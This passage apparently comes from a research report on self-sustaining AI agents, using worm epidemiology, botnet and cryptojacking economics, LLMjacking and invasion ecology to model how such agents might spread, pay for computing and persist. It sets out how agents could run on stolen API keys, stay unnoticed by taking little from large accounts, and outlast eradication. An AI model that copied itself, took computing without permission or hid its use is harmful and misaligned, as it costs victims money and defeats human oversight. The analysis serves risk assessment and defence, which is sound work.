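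But Conficker was not harmless to its hosts. Over six weeks in 2014, 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous program, also appeared in Conficker's records. Comparing the records day by day reduced the overlap to 6%, still far more than chance would produce, since each program had infected only a small share of users. The overlap doesn't prove that Conficker let GameoverZeus in, because a neglected computer is open to both. Still, owners who tolerated Conficker because it seemed inactive were also leaving their computers without updates.

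Mozi, a botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices, has survived without an operator. In late 2023, an unknown party sent out a program that replaced the Mozi software and shut down its activity. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still counted an average of about 12,500 infected devices per day during 2025, close to what earlier researchers had found before the shutdown. Every infected device stores a copy of the software and passes it on, so there is no central server to seize.

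Half of Mozi's infections lasted less than about 10 hours, and the average was 49 hours, so Mozi must infect thousands of devices a day to keep its numbers level. A small core of 83 devices, which stayed active throughout the study, keeps the network connected. Of the other devices, 71% had at least one core device in their contact lists.

Mohammed and colleagues found no new versions of Mozi, and the newest flaw it exploits dates from 2022. They suggest that it survives because owners leave devices unpatched or connect additional vulnerable ones. In one Pakistani provider's network, the number of infected sources rose from 4 to 1,014, possibly because old equipment had come online.

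If owners keep adding vulnerable devices, the second equation becomes dv/dt = n − pv, where n is the number added per unit of time, as a share of the original vulnerable population. The vulnerable share then settles at n/p instead of falling to zero. If owners add 1% a month and patch or retire 5% a month, the share settles at 20%, and the worm persists as long as 0.2K exceeds c + p. A worm can therefore maintain a stable population for years without adapting, earning money or benefiting anyone, as long as people keep adding vulnerable devices.

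### Networks in which a few machines have most of the links

The equations so far assume that every machine is equally likely to infect every other. That suits a worm that tries random addresses, but not one that follows email contacts. On the internet and in many other networks, most members have few links and a small number have very many. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) studies how infections spread through such networks.

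In their model, infection passes along a link at rate ν and infected machines recover at rate δ, after which they can catch it again. The ratio λ = ν/δ measures how easily the infection spreads. It dies out if λ is below a threshold, which *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* gives as

λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

where k is a machine's number of links and the angle brackets mean an average. The square appears because a machine with many links is both more likely to catch the infection and able to pass it to more others. If 990 machines have 4 links each and 10 machines have 400, the average is about 8 and the threshold is 0.005. If all 1,000 had about 8 links, the threshold would be 0.126, or 25 times as high.

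In a *scale-free* network, the number of machines with k links falls off as a power of k. For many such networks, ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing as the network does, so the threshold approaches zero and even an infection that spreads very poorly can persist. However, it persists at a very low level. In the network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated, the infected share is approximately

2e^(−1/(3λ))

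This gives 7% for λ = 0.1 and 0.25% for λ = 0.05. If every machine had exactly six links, the average here, the threshold would be about 0.17, and both infections would die out.

For λ = 0.02, the formula gives about one infected machine in nine million. A network of a million machines would average less than one infected machine, so in practice the infection would die out. This helps show why finite networks do have a threshold. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, explains that a network's size limits how many links any machine can have, and that other constraints may lower that limit. But it also warns that treating all machines as equally connected can put the threshold ten or more times too high. The arrangement of the links also matters. In *Finite epidemic thresholds in fractal scale-free 'large-world' networks* (2008), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues constructed scale-free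 networks that have a threshold, in which infections have to take long routes between parts of the network.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani supported their theory with records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Typical strains remained rare but lasted between 6 and 14 months, even though antivirus software could usually remove them within weeks of their discovery. They also wrote in 2001 that no virus in the wild had ever been seen to grow exponentially, but Code Red did so that same year by trying random addresses instead of following links between people.

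Worms that spread through software packages follow the links between packages and the developers who maintain them. Programmers build software from packages that others publish in shared registries, and some developers maintain dozens of packages. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript. It stole developers' access credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages those developers maintained. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages.

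Shai-Hulud used valid credentials, so a patch alone would not have stopped it, and developers had to replace those credentials. But one company controlled the registry and could delete infected packages for everyone, while nobody had that kind of control over the home devices that carry Mozi.

### Worms written to help

Programmers have also used self-spreading software to remove other self-spreading software. In the early 1970s, a program called Creeper moved between computers on the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, and one version copied itself as it went. Shoch and Hupp recount that another program, Reaper, followed Creeper through the network and logged out the copies it found.

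The Welchia worm did something similar on a much larger scale in August 2003. It entered Windows computers through the flaw that the Blaster worm was using, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. But its search for more computers produced so much traffic that it disrupted company and government networks. A patched computer may have been better off even if its owner was worse off. As with Slammer, whether the host gained depends on whether we count one machine as the host or everything its owner runs.

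Hajime, which appeared in 2016, infects the same kinds of device as Mirai. SIDN Labs, the research team of the Dutch domain registry, describes it as more advanced than Mirai in managing its bots and exploiting flaws. It blocks several routes that other worms use to get in, but only until the device restarts. It also displayed a message in which its author claimed to be securing systems.

Blocking rivals is weak evidence of good intentions, because Mirai also killed competing infections and shut down the remote-login services that other attackers could use. A camera with Hajime is better off only if something worse would otherwise have infected it, and only while Hajime's author leaves it alone. Showing whether owners gained would require a removal test on comparable devices.

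### What changes when the worm is an AI agent

An agent that carries its own model is much larger than a worm. An open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, about 43 million times the size of Slammer. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 21 minutes. The new host would also need enough memory and processing power to run it, which rules out the cameras and routers that Mozi runs on.

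K is lower when suitable hosts are scarce. Suppose that only one in a thousand of the servers open to Code Red could also run an agent's model. An agent that tried random addresses at the same speed as Code Red would have a K of 0.0018 per hour. The number of copies would take 16 days to double, even if every transfer were instant and nobody removed any. If daily restarts erased the copies, R0 would be about 0.04, and the agents would soon disappear.

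An agent could avoid much of this by choosing its targets. It could also call a model that runs elsewhere, but all its copies would then depend on access to that model. Conficker kept spreading after infected machines lost contact with its creators because it needed no instructions from them, whereas agents that lost their only model could no longer plan anything.

Agents can adapt more easily than worms. A worm usually relies on a fixed set of flaws, so each patch permanently reduces its supply of hosts. Code Red's first version spread slowly because all its copies tried the same lists of addresses, and it became a global outbreak only after someone corrected how it chose them. Mirai needed a programmer to add an exploit for the router flaw that raised its infections to 600,000. An agent might make such changes itself, and researchers have begun to test this with worms driven by language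 models. In the equation, v would then rise whenever the agent found a new way in, and owners would have to patch flaws faster than the agent found new ones.

An agent that rewrites its own copying routine could also break it and repeat the accident at Xerox. If the new version crashed each host and kept looking for another, it would damage machines without gaining any computing power.

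## What botnets and stolen computing reveal about restraint

A botnet is a network of compromised machines that someone else uses, usually to make money. Conficker and Mozi lasted for years without earning anything, but most botnets exist because a stolen machine brings in more than it costs to get. Their operators must choose between taking as much as possible from a machine and taking less to keep it longer, and self-sustaining agents would face the same choice. Crawley and Tanaka name cryptojacking, the mining of cryptocurrency on other people's computers without permission, as a precedent for agents that take computing power.

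### When a stolen machine pays for itself

Suppose a machine costs C to infect and brings in r a day until its owner cleans it. It pays for itself if it lasts longer than C/r days. If owners clean a share γ of infected machines each day, the average machine lasts 1/γ days, and the botnet makes money only if

r/(γC) > 1

The left-hand side is also a botnet's R0 if the operator spends all the income on more machines, because each machine's income then buys r/C new ones a day.

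Criminal pay-per-install services infect computers and charge customers for each one that runs the customer's program. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four of these services between August 2010 and February 2011, using programs that imitated the services' own software. A thousand infections cost $100 to $180 in the most sought-after countries, often the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the cheapest regions, mostly in Asia. Of the 20 most common malware families at the time, 12 spread through such services.

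*Spamalytics*, an experiment on the Storm botnet in spring 2008, measured what a machine could earn by sending spam. The researchers intercepted about 1.5% of Storm's output and changed the links to point to their own copy of an online pharmacy, which charged nobody. Over 19 days, 31,348 machines tried to send 347.6 million emails, which led to 28 attempted purchases worth $2,731.88, or about 0.46 cents per machine per day. The true figure was probably higher, because machines often switched to parts of Storm that the researchers could not see.

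In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) examined 1.2 million malware samples and traced payments to the wallets named in them. Miners usually join a pool, which combines their computing and shares the rewards. One pool gave the researchers figures for two wallets in the most profitable campaign. The first had earned 362.6 coins of the cryptocurrency Monero from 5,352 internet addresses, and the second 1,283.7 coins from 8,099. At the campaign's average of about $122 a coin, that is roughly $8 and $19 per address. If the wallets were active from the campaign's start in June 2016 until the pool banned them in October 2018, they earned about 0.97 and 2.27 cents per address per day.

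| Source of income | Income per machine per day | Break-even time at 18 cents a machine | Break-even time at 0.8 cents a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spam, 2008 | 0.46 cents | 39 days | 1.7 days |
| Mining, first wallet, 2016–18 | 0.97 cents | 19 days | 20 hours |
| Mining, second wallet, 2016–18 | 2.27 cents | 8 days | 8 hours |

These payback times are rough estimates because the prices and incomes come from different years, several machines can share one internet address, and the pharmacy would have kept part of each sale. Still, even a spam machine bought at the highest price would have paid for itself in weeks, and owners often leave infections in place for much longer.

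A machine that sends spam can also stop being valuable to a thief while it is still infected. Most of Storm's machines appeared on a blacklist that mail services use to reject spam. Among the machines that were added to the list after they began spamming, the median delay was an hour and a half. Blacklisting lowers r, but it doesn't help the owner of the infected computer.

### Cheap machines invite rough use

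The price of infection also affects how hard an operator should work each machine. Suppose an operator can manage a fixed number of machines and replaces every one that owners clean. Gentle use earns 1 cent per machine per day and loses 1% of the machines each day. Rough use earns 2 cents but loses 10%. (The prices below are real, but these rates are only illustrative.)

If a replacement costs 18 cents, gentle use makes a profit of 0.82 cents per machine per day and rough use makes 0.2 cents. If a replacement costs 0.8 cents, gentle use makes 0.99 cents and rough use makes 1.92 cents. The two are equally profitable at about 11 cents. A thief who can buy another host for less than a cent has little reason to spare any of them, much like a parasite in the trade-off model of virulence that would soon lose its host anyway.

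Attempts to shut botnets down are also less effective because infected machines are cheap to replace. At the prices Caballero and colleagues recorded, an operator who lost 10,000 machines could replace them for $1,800 in the United States or Britain, and for $80 in the cheapest regions. The researchers suggested targeting the services that sell infections, because many botnets depend on the same few sellers, and above all finding and arresting the people who run them.

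Operators do limit one thing, the size of their botnets. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found forum users who recommended keeping a mining botnet below 2,000 machines, since pools may ban a wallet that too many machines mine for. A smaller botnet has fewer victims, but each may suffer just as much. Operators of larger botnets can also get around the limit by routing their machines through a few intermediate servers (proxies), so that the pool receives connections only from those servers.

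### One dollar gained, fifty-three lost

A thief's income from stolen computing is a poor guide to the victim's loss. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) compared the two for TeamTNT, a name used by someone who hijacked cloud servers to mine Monero. Lang works for Sysdig, which sells cloud security. Sysdig found about $8,100 worth of Monero in ten wallets linked to TeamTNT. Its researchers then tested mining on many kinds of rented Amazon server and found that one coin cost about $11,000 to produce. From this, they estimated that TeamTNT's victims paid $430,000, or $53 for every dollar the thief made.

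The ratio is less certain than it looks. It uses Monero's April 2022 price, and if the coin had been worth twice as much, victims would have lost about $27 for every dollar TeamTNT gained. More importantly, Sysdig calculated the $430,000 from the price of equivalent servers, not from victims' bills. TeamTNT broke into many servers that customers were already running. A customer who rents a server at a fixed hourly rate pays the same whether or not a miner is on it, so by the removal test the loss is slower work or the cost of an extra server. The customer pays the full price only if the thief uses stolen credentials to start new servers, which Sysdig believed TeamTNT wanted to do. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* notes that constant mining can also wear out hardware sooner, a cost that the cloud bill leaves out.

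The same article says the campaign used more than 10,000 compromised machines. If we assume 10,000, the thief made about 81 cents per machine and the victims lost about $43. Only the 81 cents affects whether the thief carries on. If infecting a machine costs 18 cents, the thief clears about 63 cents whether the owner loses $43 or nothing. A self-sustaining agent could likewise earn barely enough to survive and still burden its host heavily.

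Stolen computing can harm the host without benefiting anyone. Monero's developers changed its mining algorithm three times between April 2018 and March 2019, and mining programs that nobody updated could no longer earn coins. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil estimate that about 72%, 89% and 96% of campaigns stopped at the three changes. But the outdated programs could go on using their hosts' processors and electricity. Cutting off the operators' income discourages new infections, but someone still has to remove the existing ones.

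### Whether malware that lasts does less harm

Some mining programs limit their use of the processor, as the trade-off model predicts. They run only when the processor is idle, which miners call idle mining, or slow down when the user opens a program that shows processor use. Idle mining probably reduces the harm to the user, although the electricity bill still rises. Slowing down when the user checks mainly hides the harm, because the program can return to full speed once the user stops checking.

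Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's data link how long a mining campaign lasted more clearly to hiding than to restraint. They grouped 2,235 campaigns by the number of coins mined. Of the 2,013 smallest, about 70% lasted less than a year, while eight of the 15 largest lasted four years. Among the largest, 27% disguised the address of their mining pool and 20% used proxies, compared with 0.3% and 2.6% of the smallest. However, the researchers did not report how much processor time the miners in each group used, so we cannot tell whether the longest-lasting campaigns also used less of it.

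The comparison also favors campaigns that started early, when coins were easy to mine and worth little. One campaign in the top ten began in 2014 and made only $53,000 from 32,886 coins, while another began in 2016 and made about $5 million from 22,520. Some campaigns may therefore rank among the largest because they ran for a long time, whatever techniques they used. Earnings were also very uneven, with one campaign making $20 million of the estimated $58 million total.

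Residential proxy botnets come closer to restraint. Their operators sell access to home internet connections, so that a customer's traffic appears to come from an ordinary household. Passing on traffic takes little processor time, and the connection is valuable only while the household keeps using it normally. An owner may notice nothing for years, but can still be harmed, for example if a website blocks the household's address or the police trace a customer's crime to it. The operator has a reason to avoid slowing the connection, but much less reason to avoid harms that the owner would never blame on the infection.

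Ransomware, by contrast, encrypts the victim's files and demands payment for the key, so the thief gains nothing by keeping the harm small or unnoticed. The files are nearly worthless to the thief, but the victim may pay a lot to get them back. The thief also needs the machine only until the victim decides whether to pay. Lang notes that ransomware is riskier for the criminal than mining, particularly if it hits a target such as a hospital and draws police attention.

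Restraint therefore seems to depend on how the thief earns money. A miner or proxy seller earns a little each day and loses future income when the owner cleans the machine, whereas a ransom arrives all at once. But even steady income may not be enough to encourage restraint, because illicit mining can be profitable after only a few hours on a cloud server, according to the security company Trend Micro.

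### When one thief evicts another

Many thieves can use one machine. When Caballero and colleagues ran a single downloader from a pay-per-install service under supervision, it downloaded a series of other malicious programs, including more downloaders, in less than ten minutes. The researchers did not see the services try to give any customer exclusive use of a machine. Each new program makes the owner more likely to notice something wrong and clean up the machine, which harms everyone who paid for an earlier installation, but the seller of the new one still collects the fee.

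Some thieves remove their rivals from the machines they take over. Trend Micro describes a constant battle between mining groups for the same cloud servers, in which every hour of access matters. Malware may also close the security hole it entered through, as Hajime did temporarily on home devices. Theory predicts that a thief with sole use of a machine will use it more gently, because it no longer has to race others for the machine's resources.

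A program that keeps worse ones off a machine can reduce the daily harm to the owner but increase the total if it goes unnoticed for longer. Suppose a miner takes 30% of a server's processor for a year and keeps out two rivals that would have taken all of it, but the owner would have noticed the overload and cleaned the server within a day. The miner takes about 110 days' worth of processor time, compared with the one day's worth its rivals would have taken.

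Patching the security hole is more clearly useful to the owner, if the patch lasts after the malware is removed. Until the owner removes the malware, anyone who buys or seizes control of it also gets access to the machine. An owner who could install the same patch without the malware would be better off still.

### Stolen access to AI models

The trade in stolen access to AI models, known as *LLMjacking*, is the closest existing market to one that would supply agents with stolen computing. Customers of a model company send a secret key with each request, and the company bills the key's owner. A thief with the key can run any task at the owner's expense without accessing the owner's machines.

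Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimated that victims could lose more than $100,000 a day when thieves used the most advanced models of the time. Actual bills have since reached that level. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports attacks that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, Google found some victims with over $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some whose total reached $1 million before the access was cut off. Smaller customers lose less, but they are also less able to absorb the loss. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a Mexican development team that normally spent $180 a month and whose bill reached $82,000 in 48 hours.

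Resellers connect the thieves with buyers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), written for Pillar Security, which sells protection against such attacks, describes one reselling operation. Bots scan the internet for AI servers that their owners have left open, other machines test those servers, and a website sells access at 40% to 60% below the normal price. Pillar's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day, and the tests usually came two to eight hours after public scans. Another research team, Unit 42, saw resellers use stolen keys within minutes, in cases where victims' charges came to nearly a million dollars. Unit 42 warns that credentials stolen by worms such as Shai-Hulud could supply these resellers for years.

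*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes demand for unofficial sellers to model companies' regional blocks and to prices that many students and individual researchers cannot afford. Not every cheap offer relies on stolen keys. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 513 software projects that turn free access to AI products into a general-purpose service, and found that 93% of them dated from 2026. One turned the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a coding assistant. Of the 1,588 routes to a model that the study traced, 304 could choose or rotate between accounts, which lets a user spread requests over several free allowances. The user can then stay within the limit on each account without showing restraint toward the company, which pays for far more use than it meant to give away.

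A thief earns much more per dollar of the victim's loss from stolen model access than from stolen processor time. A reseller that offers a 50% discount collects 50 cents for each dollar of use billed to the victim, so the victim loses about $2 for each dollar the reseller gains, compared with Sysdig's figure of $53 for mining. An agent that used a stolen key to run itself would not have to find a buyer. Flat-rate plans can increase the victim's loss relative to the seller's gain. David reports that a service called Jet Night, which Google believes runs on stolen keys, sells unlimited use for about $60 a month. A very active agent of the kind Bollinger and colleagues described would use about $75 worth of tokens a day, or $2,250 a month. If the service allowed that much use, the victims would lose almost $38 for each dollar the seller received.

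The agent's costs would fall from $75 a day to $2, so it could break even far more easily. It could also run on stolen computing without breaking into anything itself. Stolen keys already power an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums, according to *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026), but that tool works for whoever buys it and does not need to cover its own costs.

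The known thefts show little restraint. The $82,000 bill would have paid for about 550 very active agents over the two days. Even one such agent would have been hard to miss on that account, because it would cost $2,250 a month, more than twelve times what the team normally spent. But the same agent would add only about 0.2% to the bill of a company that spends $1 million a month. An agent could last longer by choosing large accounts and using little of each.

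Thieves have good reasons not to show restraint. Any number of them can hold a copy of the same key, so another thief may take whatever one leaves unused. The owner may cancel the key at any time, and new keys seem easy to get. Under these conditions, the trade-off model and the prices of infected computers both favor rough use. But the record is biased toward rough use, because victims report only the thefts they notice. It would not include a thief who has taken $50 a month from a large company for two years without being noticed.

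### A botnet's profits go to a person

Botnets differ from self-sustaining agents in an important way, because a botnet's profit goes to a human operator, who may spend it, quit, sell the business or go to prison. The first mining wallet had an income of 0.97 cents per machine per day. At a price of 18 cents per machine and an assumed loss of 1% of machines a day, an operator who put all the income into new machines would grow the botnet by about 4.4% a day, doubling it roughly every 16 days. If the operator kept 90% of the income, the botnet would shrink by about 0.5% a day. A self-sustaining agent has no living expenses, so it could spend all its income on copies for as long as there were machines to buy.

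People also neglect their botnets. Most of the mining campaigns ended when Monero changed its rules, apparently because updating the software on every machine was too much trouble or expense. An agent could update its own software, and would have a stronger reason to if its survival depended on the income. The rule change stopped most human miners without anyone having to find them, but this method might work less well against agents.

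The other difference is arrest. Lang found very little evidence that TeamTNT was more than one person, so a single arrest could probably have ended the operation. A group of agents that shared one wallet or one model account would have a similar weak point, but agents that each held their own funds would not. The threat of arrest also restrains criminals who are still free, whatever the value of the host, and Lang cites the lower risk as one attraction of mining over ransomware. An agent without a human operator might not fear arrest, and its treatment of a machine would then depend more on what the machine was worth to it and how easily it could get another.

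## What biological invasions show about newcomers

People build botnets to exploit machines, so botnets are a poor guide to how an average newcomer treats its host. The plants and animals that people carry to new places are a more varied sample. Some arrive as crops or garden flowers and others by accident in cargo, and their effects range from useful to ruinous. Ecologists call a species *alien* in any place outside its natural range where it lives because people moved it there.

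### From arrival to spread

*A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) divides an invasion into four stages, each with barriers that stop some species. The last column of the table applies this framework to self-sustaining agents.

| Stage | Barriers for a species | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Geography | The model's weights leave the developer's computers through publication or theft; distance hardly matters |
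| Introduction | Captivity or cultivation | The agent runs outside any test environment and without a sponsor who can stop it |
| Establishment | Survival and reproduction | Agents obtain computing, and start new agents at least as fast as existing ones stop |
| Spread | Dispersal and unfamiliar environments | Agents reach other providers with different software, prices and defenses |

Computing has no equivalent of a native range, where a species evolved alongside its rivals and enemies. An agent may also skip the captivity stage if someone launches it on a rented server with its own wallet and no way to recall it.

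Blackburn and colleagues assign a stage to each population, because one species can be at different stages in different places. The budgerigar, an Australian parrot, is a common cage bird in Britain, where escaped birds soon die. On the island of Tresco, a free-flying flock bred between 1972 and 1975, but apparently only because people gave it food and shelter. In Florida, budgerigars spread widely and then declined for unknown reasons. Like the Tresco flock, a population of agents that lives on donations or free trial accounts could multiply for years and still collapse when the support ended.

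For species that spread by wandering short distances, a simple model predicts that the edge of the range advances at a constant speed:

V = 2√(rD)

Here r is the population's growth rate and D measures how widely individuals disperse, so a species that multiplies four times as fast advances only twice as fast. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* (2025) reports that five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905 and that their descendants spread across Europe in less than three decades, at a nearly constant speed. But the formula often fails when a few individuals travel far. *Population Ecology of Insect Invasions and Their Management* (Liebhold and Tobin, 2008) reports that Argentine ants spread about three times as fast with long-distance jumps as without them. An agent can copy itself to another continent as easily as to the next machine, so there would be no advancing front where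 defenders could stop it.

### How many newcomers succeed

The British ecologist Mark Williamson proposed the *tens rule*, which says that about a tenth of introduced species establish themselves and about a tenth of those become pests. In some later versions, the second tenth refers to species that spread rather than those that become pests. Either way, only about one introduced species in a hundred would get through both steps.

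Vertebrates have done much better. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, found that about half of the introduced species established themselves and about half of those spread, or about a quarter of all introduced species. People had introduced only about 5% of each continent's native vertebrates to the other, so introduction was the step that excluded the most species. For agents, the corresponding step is the decision to publish a model's weights or to launch an agent without a means of stopping it.

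The share of introduced species that succeed also depends on how long they have been present. *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders* (Schmidt and Drake, 2011) covers 7,866 ornamental plants cultivated in Hawaii between 1840 and 1999. Only 5.3% had *naturalized*, meaning they had formed self-sustaining wild populations. Among the 815 species that had been in Hawaii for more than 80 years, the share was 31%, which implies about 2.4% for the more recent arrivals. Time may not explain the whole difference, because the older group may have contained hardier or more widely planted species. Even so, a count that includes many recent arrivals will probably understate how many eventually succeed.

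Missing records distort the count in the other direction. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* points out that most failed introductions are unknown. The same could happen with agents if developers publicized the one that covered its costs for a year but not the hundred that ran out of money in a week. So no single success rate from ecology applies to agents, though the vertebrate figures are a reason not to assume that nearly all newcomers fail.

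### What helps a newcomer establish itself

The best-supported predictor of establishment is *propagule pressure*, the number of individuals that people release and how often they release them. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined 56 studies of plants and animals and found that larger introductions succeeded more often. In 11 experimental studies, ten times as many founders raised the odds of establishment (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) about 11-fold. If 10 founders had a 20% chance, 100 would have about a 74% chance. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 individuals.

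More launches also make it more likely that at least one will succeed. If each launch of a self-sustaining agent had a 1% chance of starting a lasting population, and the launches were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 63% after 100 launches and 95% after 300. An open-weight model allows many people to launch agents without telling one another. A laboratory that tested its own agents carefully would learn the chance per launch, but not how many launches there would be.

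Repeated arrivals do not guarantee that a species will establish itself, however. American port inspectors intercepted the European spruce bark beetle 286 times between 1985 and 2001, yet it has never established itself in North America, according to Liebhold and Tobin's 2008 review. A healthy tree can fight off a few beetles, so they must attack in large groups, and the few that arrive together are probably not enough. The five muskrats did not need a large group. Agents that must work together to obtain computing would resemble the beetles and need a minimum population to persist, whereas an agent that can rent a server alone would resemble the muskrats. Distance would weaken agents less than beetles, since agents on different continents can still cooperate.

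Ecologists have also proposed the *enemy release hypothesis*, which Jeschke et al. (2012) define as the claim that the absence of enemies in the new range is a cause of invasion success. Biological weed control applies this idea by importing insects that eat the weed in its native range. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* cites rates of 61% for the establishment of these insects and 32% for successful control. Exposure to an old enemy therefore does suppress some weeds. The failures are harder to interpret, because an imported insect may die out before its effect on the weed can test the hypothesis.

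A new AI agent might have a similar advantage if security software recognized only older threats, although an invasive species leaves its enemies behind, while the agent's would not exist yet. Defenders could write a detection rule in days and share it with thousands of computer owners, whereas a native insect might take many generations to start eating an unfamiliar plant. The agent would keep its advantage only until someone studied it, unless it changed as fast as the rules did.

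Evidence that disturbed habitats, such as cleared land and gardens, favor newcomers is mixed. Some introduced flatworms tolerate altered habitats well, and many are found only in parks, gardens and plant nurseries. But Jeschke and Strayer's comparison of the two continents did not support the idea that North America resists newcomers better because its wildlife is richer and less disturbed. Blackburn and colleagues left disturbance out of their scheme because it takes many forms and species respond to it differently. Perkins, Leger and Nowak (2011), in *Invasion triangle*, attribute success to the combination of the newcomer's traits, the resident species and the site's conditions. In computing, a rushed move to a new cloud service might leave forgotten accounts for agents to use, while a different disturbance, such as replacing every password, would shut them out.

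In *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America* (2006), Jeschke and Strayer knew of no generally strong predictor of invasion success other than propagule pressure, which is how many individuals are introduced and how often. But they cited evidence that pets, domestic animals and other species that live around people often succeed, although people also introduce such species more often. Self-sustaining agents would live entirely among people's machines and could benefit both from living around people and from being introduced often.

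A newcomer's past behavior elsewhere, when there is a record of it, is a useful guide to how it will behave. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) notes that whether a species is invasive elsewhere has high predictive power. But *Global Impacts Dataset of Invasive Alien Species (GIDIAS)* reports that about a quarter of the first records of alien species in a country or territory are of species never recorded as alien anywhere else. The first self-sustaining agents would also lack such a record.

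### Why a quiet start is weak evidence

Many invaders stay rare or unnoticed for years, which ecologists call a *lag phase*. The spongy moth (formerly gypsy moth) went unnoticed for about 12 years after its accidental release in North America. Foresters discovered the emerald ash borer there in 2002, probably one or two decades after it arrived. By then it had spread through a large part of Michigan and Ontario. Some species may take most of a century to naturalize, judging from garden plants in Hawaii.

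Liebhold and Tobin list several possible causes of the lag before a new population becomes noticeable. A species may adapt to its new home, alter the habitat in its own favor, or gain genetic diversity from later introductions. A lag may also occur without any such change, because a small population that grows steadily takes time to become visible. If ten agents increased by 10% a week and owners noticed them only when there were 10,000, detection would take about 73 weeks. Halfway through, there would be only about 300 agents.

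Early observations can be almost useless for predicting the eventual outcome. If 30% of introduced plants spread eventually but none does so in its first 30 years, a plant that has stayed put for 20 years still has a 30% chance of spreading. A year without complaints about an AI agent would be more informative if harmful agents usually caused trouble within weeks than if they did so only after demand for servers rose or their numbers grew.

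The length of a lag in a biological invasion does not predict the length of one among AI agents, because agents could copy themselves in hours and change without waiting for a mutation. A lag could also end suddenly if a developer released a better model and every agent switched to it. Observers would need to count agents throughout a quiet period to tell slow growth from no growth.

### How much harm newcomers do

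More than 37,000 alien species have become established worldwide, according to *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts*, a factsheet from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity research. More than 3,500 of them, or roughly one in ten, have documented harmful effects. IPBES's *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (2023) estimates that biological invasions cost the world more than $423 billion in 2019.

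The other nine-tenths may not be harmless. Blackburn and colleagues warn that when an established species has no reported impact, in most cases this may be because evidence is lacking. The cost estimate also has gaps. *The impacts of biological invasions* (2025) explains that lost biodiversity and cultural value are difficult or impossible to express in money, and that critics judged an influential early cost estimate biased because of inconsistent methods and speculative extrapolation. It would likewise be hard to put a monetary value on trust in online services lost because of AI agents, though the agents' electricity bills would be easy to add up.

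Some alien species are useful to people, who have moved honey bees around the world on purpose, and some benefit native species. But a species introduced for a useful purpose may not stay where people put it. Growers introduced the harlequin ladybird to control crop pests, and it spread far beyond the places where they wanted it, including across Britain. Careful selection may reduce this risk. Among organisms released to control weeds, 8.4% affected plants other than their targets, and 0.8% did so at a moderate to massive level.

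Harm also does not require a lasting population. Blackburn and colleagues mention a single fox that had an impact on Garden Island in Western Australia without founding a population. Similarly, one agent that deleted a company's records could do more damage than a thousand that each used a little electricity. Tests of whether agents can multiply would not detect this kind of harm.

Ecologists grade harm to native species with the *Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa (EICAT)*, a standard from the International Union for Conservation of Nature. Its five levels depend on whether the damage reaches individuals, populations or whole communities, and on whether it can be reversed. The final column below gives an illustrative equivalent for computing.

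| EICAT level | Effect on native species | Possible counterpart in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Concern | Negligible | Machines work as well as before |
| Minor | Individuals do worse, but their population does not fall | Machines slow down or bills rise |
| Moderate | A population declines | An owner has to run fewer services |
| Major | A species disappears locally but could return if the alien were gone | A service stops until the agent is removed |
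| Massive | A species disappears locally and the loss is irreversible | The only copy of important data is lost |

A separate category, Data Deficient, distinguishes unstudied species from those found to do little harm. An equivalent label would be useful for agents, because "no known harm" could describe either case.

Under EICAT, assessors grade each species by the most severe harm it has caused. An agent that benefited 999 owners and permanently destroyed the data of one could therefore rank as Massive, even though its average effect might be positive. EICAT also leaves out benefits, so a helpful agent and an indifferent one would both count as Minimal Concern. Investigators could use it to grade the severity of a parasitic relation, but they would still need the removal test to tell mutualistic agents from indifferent ones.

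### What makes eradication work

Eradication succeeds more often than the famous failures suggest. In *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs*, Tobin, Kean and colleagues (2013) collected 672 programs against insects and related animals in 91 countries. Of the 505 with a known outcome, 395 (78%) succeeded. Pluess and colleagues found a success rate of 51% among 173 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, but they counted unfinished campaigns as failures. If Tobin and colleagues had done the same, their rate would have been 59%. They also acknowledge that agencies probably report successes more often than failures.

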